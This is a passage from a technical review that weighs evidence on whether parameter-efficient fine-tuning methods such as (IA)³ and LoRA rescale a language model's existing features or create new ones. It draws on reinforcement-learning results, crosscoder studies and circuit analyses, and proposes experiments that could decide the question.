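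The result for LoRA at rank 1 isn't evidence that tuning requires a minimum number of trainable parameters either. It scored 40.5, the same as the untrained model, and Yin and colleagues list it as training 0.0015% of the parameters. But the number of parameters LoRA trains is proportional to its rank, and rank 32 trains 1.55%, so rank 1 must train about 0.05%. That is more than ten times the share they list for LN tuning, which scored higher.

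### How far could the multipliers have moved?

Yin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. At that rate, 1,024 training steps with a typical optimizer could only move a multiplier within the range of about 0.99 to 1.01. Liu and colleagues used a rate 300 times higher.

If the software stored the multipliers in a 16-bit format, they may not have changed at all, which would have left the model exactly as it was. In bfloat16, the most common format in training, the numbers closest to 1 are about 0.996 and 1.008. Adding 0.00001 to 1 therefore rounds back to 1, no matter how many times the step is repeated.

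A collapse would not be expected in either case. Unchanged multipliers would give the untrained score, and changes of up to 1% would probably give a similar score, as they did in LN tuning at the same learning rate. Small changes in many layers can add up, but they would cause a collapse only if training had shifted them together in a direction that lowers the reward.

This leaves a fault in the setup as the most likely cause, though that is inferred from the published settings and nobody seems to have confirmed it. Putting the vectors in the wrong places wouldn't alone explain the result, because multipliers near one barely change the model wherever they are. A wrong starting value or a mistake in transferring the vectors between programs is more likely.

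Yin and colleagues generated the sample solutions with vLLM, a separate program that needs the current version of the model. If the training software merges the rescaling vectors into 16-bit weights before each round and then divides them out again, rounding errors can build up in weights that should be frozen. Yin and colleagues list the numerical stability of merging, and mismatches between training and inference, as problems for future work.

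The individual scores are consistent with slight damage to the weights. Accuracy fell from 32.4% to 0.7% on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition whose problems call for long solutions, but only from 14.2% to 12.8% on Minerva, a set of science problems. Small errors have more chances to ruin a solution that runs to thousands of tokens, though other faults could produce the same pattern.

The learning rate in *PeRL* (2025) may have come from *Tina* (2025), which trained the same 1.5B model with LoRA. According to the README in its released code, *PeRL* took some of its settings from *Tina*. Yin and colleagues tried other learning rates only for LoRA, and only lower ones.

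The trained checkpoints are also public, so anyone can test this explanation by measuring how far the (IA)³ vectors are from 1, then setting them all to 1 and repeating the evaluation. If the score stayed near 22, something other than the vectors would be at fault.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Other experiments show directly that reinforcement learning can work with very few trained parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a method called TinyLoRA. It splits a weight matrix W into the directions in which it acts most strongly (its singular value decomposition) and keeps the top r of them, written U, Σ and V. The adapted matrix is

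W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where P₁ to P_u are fixed random r × r matrices. Only the coefficients v₁ to v_u are trained, and many weight matrices can share the same ones, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

The next table shows the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models on six math tests after reinforcement learning.

| Trained parameters, 3B model | Accuracy (%) | Trained parameters, 7B model | Accuracy (%) |
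|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | None | 40.3 |
| 16 | 37.1 | 13 | 50.1 |
| 252 | 45.0 | 196 | 53.2 |
| 129,024 | 46.9 | 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All | 48.0 | All | 55.2 |

In the 7B model, training 13 parameters gave 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. In the 3B model, training 16 parameters gave only 29%, so the larger model needed fewer parameters to get a similar share of the gain.

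The study's best-known result is less certain. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76% to 91%. But their results for the six tests list the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after. The higher starting score comes from another research group. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore depend on how researchers prompt the untrained model and read its answers.

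Supervised training on written solutions did much worse than reinforcement learning at this size. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues explain this by the amount of information that training has to store. When the model writes four solutions to a problem, the four rewards contain at most four bits. A written solution contains far more, including details of wording that don't help with other problems, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce all of it. In their experiments, supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters.

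Yin and colleagues suggest the opposite, that reinforcement learning needs more expressive power than supervised training. Differences between the two studies could explain some of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason at length, and even full fine-tuning improved it only slightly. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best.

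The choice of learning rate matters more as the number of parameters shrinks. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a later study that uses TinyLoRA, explains why. If each of the u coefficients moves by η per step, the r × r matrix changes by about ηr√u. With 100 coefficients instead of 10,000, the learning rate has to be ten times higher for the weights to change at the same speed. Using a single learning rate for all methods therefore puts those with the fewest parameters at a disadvantage.

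TinyLoRA's success also casts doubt on Yin and colleagues' explanation for PiSSA's collapse. They argue that PiSSA fails because it changes the weight matrix along its strongest directions, while reinforcement learning tends to change it along others. But TinyLoRA can only change a matrix along its strongest directions, and it works well. PiSSA and MiLoRA train as many parameters as LoRA, so their collapses can't be due to a shortage of parameters. Both methods subtract their starting matrices from the frozen weights, which creates another way for the software to load the wrong version of the model.

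Shifts also work in reinforcement learning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only steering vectors, which are added to the model's activations much like the shift adapters of Gröger and colleagues. The resulting models matched the math scores of models whose weights were all trained with reinforcement learning. Other tasks may need more capacity, according to the paper, which didn't try many training settings.

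These results show that a method can succeed while training few parameters. They don't prove that (IA)³ would succeed, because neither TinyLoRA nor a steering vector multiplies individual channels. The direct test would be to train (IA)³ in the setup that Morris and colleagues used, with learning rates up to at least 0.01.

### What a suitable learning rate achieves

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* gives a better estimate of what rescaling can and can't do because it uses a learning rate chosen separately for each kind of method. The researchers adapted Qwen3-Omni, a model for text, images, video and sound, to predict the brain activity of four people watching the television series *Friends*. The model received the same episodes, and a trained linear layer turned its activations into predictions for 1,000 brain regions. The score is the correlation between predicted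 and measured activity.

| | Trained parameters in the model | Correlation | Share of LoRA's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0 | 0.2907 | – |
| (IA)³ | 57,344 | 0.3127 | 62% |
| (IA)³, also inside the experts | 3.18 million | 0.3177 | 76% |
| Adapter layers | 8.52 million | 0.3190 | 79% |
| LoRA | 8.91 million | 0.3263 | 100% |

(Qwen3-Omni divides its feed-forward layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. The linear layer has another 52.3 million parameters and was trained in every case, including the first.)

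The gap between (IA)³ and LoRA is much better evidence of a real limit than the reinforcement learning result, because it is far larger than the differences between repeated LoRA runs and (IA)³ had a suitable learning rate. The number of parameters alone doesn't explain this limit. Using 55 times as many multipliers closed only about a third of the gap, and adapter layers of nearly the same size as LoRA still performed much worse than LoRA. Full fine-tuning, with 20 billion trained parameters, did slightly worse than LoRA. LoRA may have an advantage here because it can mix existing channels in new ways, which a multiplier in a single layer can't do.

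The researchers suggest that multipliers need a much higher learning rate than LoRA because rounding removes changes smaller than about 0.4% in a 16-bit activation. They say LoRA has no such limit, but it adds its output to an activation that may be in the same format, in which case rounding would remove small changes there too.

The more important difference may be in the trained parameters. Rounding prevents a 16-bit number near 1 from changing by 0.00001, but not one near zero. Even without rounding, a change of 0.01 can be large for LoRA's small entries, but changing a scale of 1 by that amount adjusts its channel by only 1%.

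### One rate for 27 datasets

The *PEFT-Bench* comparison by Belanec and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method on Llama 3 8B Instruct, rather than tuning it for each one. The average scores over all 27 datasets were 74.7 for (IA)³, 75.3 for BitFit, 77.8 for LN tuning and 80.1 for LoRA.

The LN tuning result is the most relevant because Llama's normalization layers, like Qwen's, have scales but no offsets, so LN tuning only rescales activations. The 266,240 parameters that Belanec and colleagues list are exactly 65 vectors of 4,096 multipliers, two for each of the 32 layers and one at the end. With less than 2% as many parameters as LoRA, pure rescaling came within 2.3 points of it, at a learning rate that had not been chosen for LN tuning.

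The misplaced feed-forward vector in this benchmark's version of (IA)³ may result from omitting a setting described in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*. To rescale the input of the second feed-forward matrix, users must name that matrix in a separate setting as well as in the list of matrices to adapt. Leaving it out of the separate setting would rescale the output instead.

The low learning rate should have done the most damage on small datasets, where training takes few steps, and the scores partly fit this. On the four GLUE tasks with more than 60,000 training examples, LoRA led (IA)³ by only 0.8 points on average, and they tied at 91.1 on one of these, MNLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. LoRA's lead was much wider on the tiny CB and WSC datasets. But it was narrow on COPA, which is also very small, and 6.8 points on the much larger WinoGrande, so the number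 of steps can't be the whole explanation.

Training also made the model worse at some tasks. With (IA)³, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.2% to 68.3%. The training data seems to be the cause, because other methods did about as badly. LN tuning and BitFit also fell to 68.3%, and LoRA fell to 69.1%, though it trains 75 times as many parameters as this version of (IA)³. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already learned to solve such problems step by step, and training on the dataset's short reference solutions may have replaced that with a worse approach. Belanec and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might suit these tasks better.

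### An unfamiliar programming language

If rescaling mostly adjusts what a model already computes, it should do worst on material the model has never seen. Esmaeili, Saberi and Fard (2024) tested something close to this in *Empirical Studies of Parameter Efficient Methods for Large Language Models of Code*. They used R, a statistical programming language that CodeLlama's developers don't list among its training languages.

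The models were trained on two tasks. One was to describe a piece of code in words, scored by BLEU against descriptions written by programmers. The other was to write code that passes a set of tests.

| | Describing code, six familiar languages (BLEU) | Describing R code (BLEU) | Python problems solved (%) | R problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, untrained | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
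| with (IA)³ | 18.5 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 17.4 |
| with LoRA | 20.3 | 10.6 | 26.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| with (IA)³ | 16.9 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| with LoRA | 18.5 | 9.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

The descriptions fit the prediction well. In the familiar languages, (IA)³ achieved 91% of LoRA's gain with both models. In R, it achieved 43% with CodeLlama and 44% with Llama 2.

When writing code in R, (IA)³ achieved two thirds of LoRA's gain with both CodeLlama and Llama 2, but in Python it achieved only 14% with CodeLlama and 52% with Llama 2. This suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main obstacle, since Python is the more familiar language to the models.

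One problem is that R wasn't really new to CodeLlama, which solved 11% of the R problems before fine-tuning. Another is that before fine-tuning, the models often repeated a finished function until they reached the length limit, so some of the gain may come from learning when to stop.

The R descriptions may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the language. Esmaeili and colleagues took them from a different dataset than the descriptions for the other six languages. They also trained the original T5, a small model for ordinary text. Python and Ruby should have been nearly as unfamiliar to it as R, yet (IA)³ still reached 88% of full fine-tuning's score in the other six languages and only 24% in R. LoRA reached 96% in those six and 35% in R.

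It is hard to tell from that last comparison, on T5 alone, whether both methods lacked the capacity to learn R. A lack of capacity would fit Esmaeili and colleagues' suggestion that methods with few trained parameters are better at using existing knowledge than at adding to it. But the results are irregular. Full fine-tuning gave T5 a score of 13.3 on R and gave CodeT5, a version trained on code, only 6.7. With CodeT5, LoRA beat full fine-tuning.

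The learning rate probably held (IA)³ back less here than in *PEFT-Bench*. Training the two Llama models on R took more than 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.0002, so a multiplier could in principle have moved by about 2. But Esmaeili and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, and the parameter shares they report are consistent with one vector each for queries, keys and values. The feed-forward neurons had no multipliers, although they account for more than half of the multipliers in the full method on Llama 2 7B. The poor results may therefore reflect the limits of rescaling attention rather than those of the full method.

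A better test would control what the model had seen in pretraining, as Gröger and colleagues did when they trained shift adapters on early checkpoints of OLMo-2. Repeating that experiment with multipliers would show whether multipliers depend on pretraining as heavily as shift adapters do.

Invented facts would be a harder test, because pretraining could not have included them and the model would have to store each one. Results from Morris and colleagues give some reason to expect that (IA)³ would do poorly on a long list of such facts. Supervised training needed about a million trained parameters to work best even on school math, and (IA)³ trains only 614,400 on Llama 2 7B.

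## Do the learned vectors gate existing features or create new ones?

The idea that fine-tuning mostly turns existing features up or down contains three claims of increasing strength, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that rescaling is enough for some tasks. Researchers can support it by freezing the weights, training the vectors and comparing the result with full fine-tuning. The few-shot and safety results already provide this evidence for some tasks.

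A stronger claim is that the pretrained model already had the features those tasks need. A good score can't establish this, because rescaling might have created them. Testing the claim requires finding the features in the model before the vectors are trained, or keeping a concept out of pretraining and checking whether rescaling then fails.

The strongest claim, about mechanism, is that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, also works mainly by gating existing features. Establishing this requires comparing a model before and after full fine-tuning and showing that changes in the strength of existing features account for the changed behavior. This claim could be false even if the other two are true, since full fine-tuning might build new features where existing ones would have been enough.

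### The same heads before and after

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism claim on one skill. A model reads which object is in each of seven lettered boxes, then has to name the object in one of them. To find the attention heads that Llama 7B uses for this, the researchers replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a scrambled version of the text and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found a circuit of 72 heads. They then replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output, in Llama 7B and in three fine-tuned versions of it.

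| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | – | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero. The original circuit therefore still works in all three fine-tuned models and gives 88% to 97% of their accuracy. But the models had most of that accuracy before fine-tuning. The original heads account for less than half of the 16 points that arithmetic training added (seven in Goat and six in FLoat).

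When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits of Goat and FLoat separately, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads do the same jobs as the original ones, with some tracking the position of the right object in the text and others using that position to fetch the object. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism and didn't replace it.

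They also copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama 7B. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned level, but this is weak evidence about where the improvement came from, because those outputs contain the answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, which is more informative because Llama's own heads still had to fetch the object.

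The study is good evidence that fine-tuning can preserve a mechanism, but finding that the same heads do the same job doesn't show that training only gated existing features. Training may have changed the directions these heads read from and write to, and the study doesn't establish what the hundred or so additional heads did before. Arithmetic training also involves no boxes, so it put little pressure on the model to develop a new mechanism for tracking them. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied a single task.

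### Old skills under a thin cover

Researchers can know exactly which skills a model had before fine-tuning if they trained it from scratch on artificial data. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on tasks such as counting letters in strings. In one version, the model had to count the letter a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in the other 0.1%. They then fine-tuned all the weights to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a.

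The model could solve this by counting a, as before, and adding one. It did so, and failed on strings without the regularity. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to restore its ability to count a. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an old skill a "wrapper". (Adding one to a count is closer to a shift than to a multiplier, so a wrapper isn't always gating in the strict sense.)

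However, the model did learn to count b when the regularity held for only some of the strings and the learning rate was higher, even though it had hardly seen that task in pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore reused an existing skill when that was easy, but could create a new one when necessary. The researchers had also planted the shortcut, which encouraged reuse.

Their experiment with simple children's stories is closer to ordinary language. They pretrained a model to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned it to stop writing twists, and then trained it to write them again. They compared it with a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists.

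Several suppressed models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so they had less to relearn. The fairest comparison is with the suppression method that reduced the share to 12%, the same as in the control.

| Stories with a twist (%) | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
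| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The suppressed models relearned the skill faster than the control model, so the first round of fine-tuning had hidden it without erasing it. But the control model caught up after 3,000 steps. With enough training, full fine-tuning can evidently teach a model a skill it didn't learn in pretraining.

### Searching for new features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers learn one from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, often called a latent, is a candidate feature. Because the dictionary has more directions than the activation has channels, it can separate features in superposition.

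A crosscoder extends this to two models. For each latent j, it computes one activation f_j from both models' activations, but it learns a separate direction for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j,base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j,chat

Leaving out constant offsets, each latent has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. Comparing the two can help show whether fine-tuning rescaled an existing feature or created a new one. If a latent has the direction (1, 0) in the base model and (2, 0) in the chat model, fine-tuning has doubled its strength. If it has (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model, it looks new.

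*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. A standard crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" latents, but most were artifacts. The standard training loss penalizes the length of every direction, which can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model uses it. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept with different latents in the two models.

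The researchers detected these errors by checking how well each chat-only direction explained the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalize their length. Most of its chat-only latents passed the check. Some of these respond to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences.

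The new latents also affect behavior. Minder and colleagues added sets of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still differed from the chat model's. Near the start of a response, the more specific half of the 3,176 most chat-specific latents removed 50% of the difference, and the other half removed 6%. All the latents in the dictionary together removed 78% there but only 59% over whole responses, so the dictionary misses much of what chat training does.

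This is the best evidence here against a simple version of the mechanism claim, but Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a truly new latent from an old one that now fires on different inputs, because the two models share f_j. Suppose the base model has a direction for polite refusals that is active in customer-service emails, and the chat model also activates it for harmful requests. The crosscoder may need a separate chat-only latent for the harmful requests, even though the direction is old and only the inputs that activate it have changed.

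About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model probably computes little that is useful at those markers, so a feature it already has can become active there for the first time after fine-tuning.

Crosscoders may also make the opposite error and miss features that only one model has, because the loss favors latents that help to reconstruct both models (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*). Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. All the crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually also produced more false positives.

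*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder designed for narrowly fine-tuned models. It found a latent connected to the trained behavior in all ten test models, while one standard crosscoder found one in five of them and another in four. A crosscoder that finds no new features may therefore have missed them.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) instead takes its dictionary from the original model, Gemma 3 1B, and keeps it fixed while the model learns four tasks. Any change in the latents must then come from the model, not from retraining the dictionary. But a fixed dictionary can only describe a new direction as a mixture of old ones or leave it out, so it is better suited to measuring how old features change than to finding new ones.

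### When to reason and how to reason

The mechanism claim may hold for some kinds of training and not for others. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine models trained to reason at length and compared each with its base model. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation (learning to imitate solutions written by a stronger model), and one with both.

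For each pair, the researchers sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 types of reasoning step, such as checking a result. They then learned one vector for each type to push the base model toward that kind of step. In the final test, the base model generated the solution. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

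The comparison is clearest for two models that both started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.5 | 61.1 |
| Base model steered toward the reinforcement learning version | 95.5 | 81.8 |
| Reinforcement learning version | 97.2 | 95.8 |
| Base model steered toward the distilled version | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Distilled version | 97.6 | 97.5 |

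Across all the pairs, steering closed 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. The 11% includes the model with both kinds of training, and the four models that were only distilled average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new ones. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that supervised training needs many more trained parameters than reinforcement learning.

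The vectors could have contained some of the ability themselves, as the shift adapters did when Gröger and colleagues trained them on a made-up table. That seems unlikely to explain most of the effect, because steering toward the reinforcement learning versions changed only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Choosing the type of step at random still closed 20% to 28% of the gap in two of the pairs, so part of the gain doesn't depend on picking the right step. The low figure for distillation might also mean that the search for vectors failed, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

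Their method finds a rule for when to check a result, which a crosscoder could easily miss because the rule may not correspond to any single direction in activation space, even if checking itself does.

### Reversing a learned vector

If a rescaling vector only turns features up and down, running it backwards should have the opposite effect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, tried this with toxicity. (IA)³ changes an activation h by (l − 1) ⊙ h. To reverse the change, they solved

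(l_neg − 1) ⊙ h = −(l − 1) ⊙ h

which gives l_neg = 2 − l. A multiplier of 1.3 becomes 0.7, and a multiplier of 1 stays at 1. They also used a weight λ to make the reversal weaker. The sensible way to apply it is 1 − λ(l − 1), so that λ = 0.6 turns 1.3 into 0.82.

They trained GPT-2 large on toxic comments, reversed what it had learned and sampled 1,000 sentences from each model.

| | Toxic sentences (%) | Perplexity |
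|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 large | 5.8 | 16.44 |
| (IA)³ trained on toxic text | 20.5 | 17.33 |
| (IA)³ reversed, λ = 0.6 | 0.9 | 16.92 |
| LoRA trained on toxic text | 34.3 | 17.00 |
| LoRA reversed, λ = 1 | 0.1 | 16.67 |
| Full fine-tuning on toxic text | 50.2 | 16.46 |
| Full fine-tuning reversed, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 16.94 |

The reversed (IA)³ vectors lowered the average toxicity score from 0.10 to 0.03, although nobody had trained them to reduce toxicity. The same channels can evidently raise or lower toxicity, as one would expect if they gate something that GPT-2 already computes.

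But reversal also worked for LoRA and full fine-tuning, which can change the direction of weight vectors as well as rescale them. For any small change Δ to a model's parameters, the effect on a smooth measure such as average toxicity is approximately g · Δ, where g is the gradient of that measure. Reversing the sign of Δ therefore reverses the sign of the effect, whether Δ rescales weight vectors or changes their direction. So the experiment shows that the learned changes act roughly linearly, which could be true with or without gating.

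### Can a channel gate one feature at a time?

Superposition makes it hard to interpret a rescaling vector as a set of controls for features. Let f be the direction of a feature. Rescaling changes only its strength, by a factor s, if

l ⊙ f = s f

This holds only if every channel in which f has a nonzero entry has the same multiplier s. Suppose "French" uses channels 1 and 2, "dog" uses channels 2 and 3, and "question" uses channels 3 and 4. Doubling "French" requires multipliers of 2 on channels 1 and 2. "Dog" then keeps its direction only if channel 3 also doubles, and "question" only if channel 4 does. When overlaps link all the channels in this way, the only rescaling that keeps every feature's direction is to multiply every channel by the same number.

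However, training only has to find multipliers whose combined effect lowers the loss on the training data, so the multipliers don't each have to control one feature. If that data never mentions dogs, distorting the "dog" feature doesn't raise the loss, and other multipliers can compensate for side effects that do. Features in the feed-forward layers are also somewhat more likely to line up with channels. (IA)³ can therefore succeed despite superposition, but a large multiplier doesn't show which feature the task needed. The safety neurons that promote food words and closing brackets are an example.

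Side effects should also make it harder to combine vectors from different tasks. Zhang and colleagues averaged modules trained on RTE and MNLI, two tasks that test whether one statement follows from another, and chose the averaging weights on validation data. The combined LoRA module averaged 82.5%, compared with 81.3% for the better single module. The combined (IA)³ vectors scored exactly the same as the MNLI vectors alone, so the best weighting may have ignored the RTE vectors. Interference could explain the lack of improvement, but so could averaging itself, which weakens both sets of changes.

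### What a small number of parameters implies

The sufficiency claim can be true without the presence claim, because later layers can compute new functions from rescaled inputs, as the two-layer example and the random networks showed. Even if real language models are too narrow for (IA)³ to build large new abilities this way, as a defender of gating could argue, it might still build many small new functions, each from parts that were already nearly right.

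The small number of trained parameters, which supporters also cite, doesn't imply a small change in behavior. A single multiplier can reverse the sign of an important neuron's activation. The parameter count limits how many different models training can produce, but it is a poor guide to how far each can be from the original.

The number of trained parameters limits how much new information fine-tuning can add. Morris and colleagues improved a model's math score by training 13 parameters. At 32 bits each, these hold 416 bits, too few to contain much mathematics, so nearly all of what the model needed must already have been there after pretraining. The same argument is much weaker for (IA)³. Its 540,672 multipliers in T0-3B hold about 1.1 megabytes at 16 bits each, as much as the plain text of a long novel. Training surely uses only part of that capacity, but the parameter count alone can't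 show that training added nothing new.

### Constrained and unconstrained training

As with the safety neurons, even conclusive evidence that (IA)³ gates existing features would not settle the mechanism claim, because (IA)³ can only rescale activations.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives a reason for caution by comparing the strongest directions of weight matrices (their top singular vectors) before and after training. LoRA often adds strong directions that resemble none of the original ones, which the paper calls "intruder dimensions", while full fine-tuning doesn't. At rank 2,048, LoRA on Llama 2 7B no longer added any, so the constraint itself seems to affect what kind of solution training finds.

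Different weight changes can leave the same mechanism in place. Prakash and colleagues found nearly the same circuit after LoRA and after full fine-tuning on the same arithmetic data. In the GPT-2 study by Lee and colleagues, full fine-tuning also gated toxic neurons, though through changes that (IA)³ can't make. Measurements on fully fine-tuned models are needed to show whether full fine-tuning works mostly by gating.

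### Rescaling features that have names

One way around superposition is to adjust the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw channels. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did this at one layer of Gemma 2 chat models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They froze the model and the dictionary and trained a small adapter to compute an adjustment v_j for each latent from the current activation x. The new activation is

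x + Σ v_j d_j

where d_j is the direction of latent j. A positive v_j strengthens the latent, a negative one weakens it, and a threshold keeps most adjustments at zero. The method adds where (IA)³ multiplies, so it can also switch on a latent that was silent.

Ferrao and colleagues used descriptions of the latents to test which kinds of features the training used. They trained the adapter on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then switched off its adjustments to one group of latents at a time. In the 2B model, the full adapter lowered the loss from 6.99 to 2.58. The loss rose to 5.12 without the adjustments to latents for style and formatting, but only to 2.63 without those for concepts such as honesty and safety. The difference was smaller in the 9B model, where the losses were 3.21 and 2.67 respectively, compared with 2.46 for the full adapter. The labels came from a language model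 that agreed only moderately to well with people, but they found that style still mattered more after allowing for labeling errors.

No experiment on raw channels can give an answer of this kind. The results for the 9B model also show why it may not carry over to ordinary training:

| Gemma 2 9B | Preference loss | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 75.7 | 34.7 |
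| Full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.8 | – |
| Feature adapter | 2.46 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Feature adapter without style latents | 2.62 | 18.6 | 5.6 |

(AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers to open-ended requests. For the last row, the researchers trained a new adapter that couldn't adjust the style latents.) In the 9B model, the adapter achieved a lower loss than full fine-tuning but lost all ability to solve the math problems, while full fine-tuning kept it. The two methods must have met the same objective in very different ways, which counts against Ferrao and colleagues' description of the adapter as a transparent proxy for preference training. In the 2B model, both methods ruined the math score.

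The experiment also bears on the presence claim, because the adapter can write only along directions learned from the original model. This is a meaningful restriction only because the adjustments were sparse, averaging 95 latents per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model. A dictionary with more latents than channels can usually produce any vector if it can combine enough of them.

The adapter also learns when to adjust each latent, much as the router does in a mixture of (IA)³ vectors. Adjustments that were the same for every input lowered the preference loss much less. The adapter may therefore be better described as learning new conditions for using old directions than as simply gating them. *DSPA* (2026) also uses the prompt to choose which latents to adjust, but without training an adapter. Neither method can find a concept that the dictionary lacks, so neither can show whether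 ordinary fine-tuning would have created such a concept.

### Experiments that could decide the question

The most direct test of the presence claim is to withhold a concept from pretraining. One could pretrain two story models like those of Jain and colleagues, differing only in whether their data contained plot twists. Training both on the same stories with twists, using (IA)³, LoRA and full fine-tuning, would then show how much each method depends on the concept having been in the pretraining data. If (IA)³ works only in the model pretrained on twists, while full fine-tuning works in both, (IA)³ depends on existing features. If (IA)³ works equally well in both, it can build the concept or assemble it from related ones, such as surprise and contradiction.

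Full fine-tuning already passes its part of this test, since the control model reached 81%. Each method would need its own learning rate, or a failure of (IA)³ would again be hard to interpret. It would also help to vary how often the concept appears in pretraining, as Jain and colleagues did with the letter b, because the pretraining data of real models usually includes at least a few examples of any concept.

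Crosscoders should be tested on a model where part of the answer is known, such as an (IA)³ model. In its first feed-forward layer, every neuron keeps its write direction and can only change how strongly it writes. If a crosscoder compares that layer's output before and after training and finds many new directions, most of them must be artifacts or old directions active under new conditions. Running the same comparison on deeper layers would then show how many apparently new features can arise from rescaling alone.

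To check whether a latent that appears only after full fine-tuning is new, one could adapt a test that Jiralerspong and Bricken used to compare different models. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and checked whether adding the direction had the same effect in both models. If a "chat-only" direction makes the base model refuse a request, then the base model could already use the feature, and chat training changed when it becomes active.

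The claim about mechanism can also be tested without further training. One could make two copies of a fully fine-tuned model. The first would restore the original directions of every neuron's read and write weights but keep their new lengths, leaving only the rescaling. The second would keep the new directions and restore the original lengths. If the first copy kept most of the new behavior, full fine-tuning would work largely as (IA)³ does. If only the second did, the next step would be to check whether the new directions had created new features or, as in the GPT-2 study, mostly changed how strongly later neurons fire.
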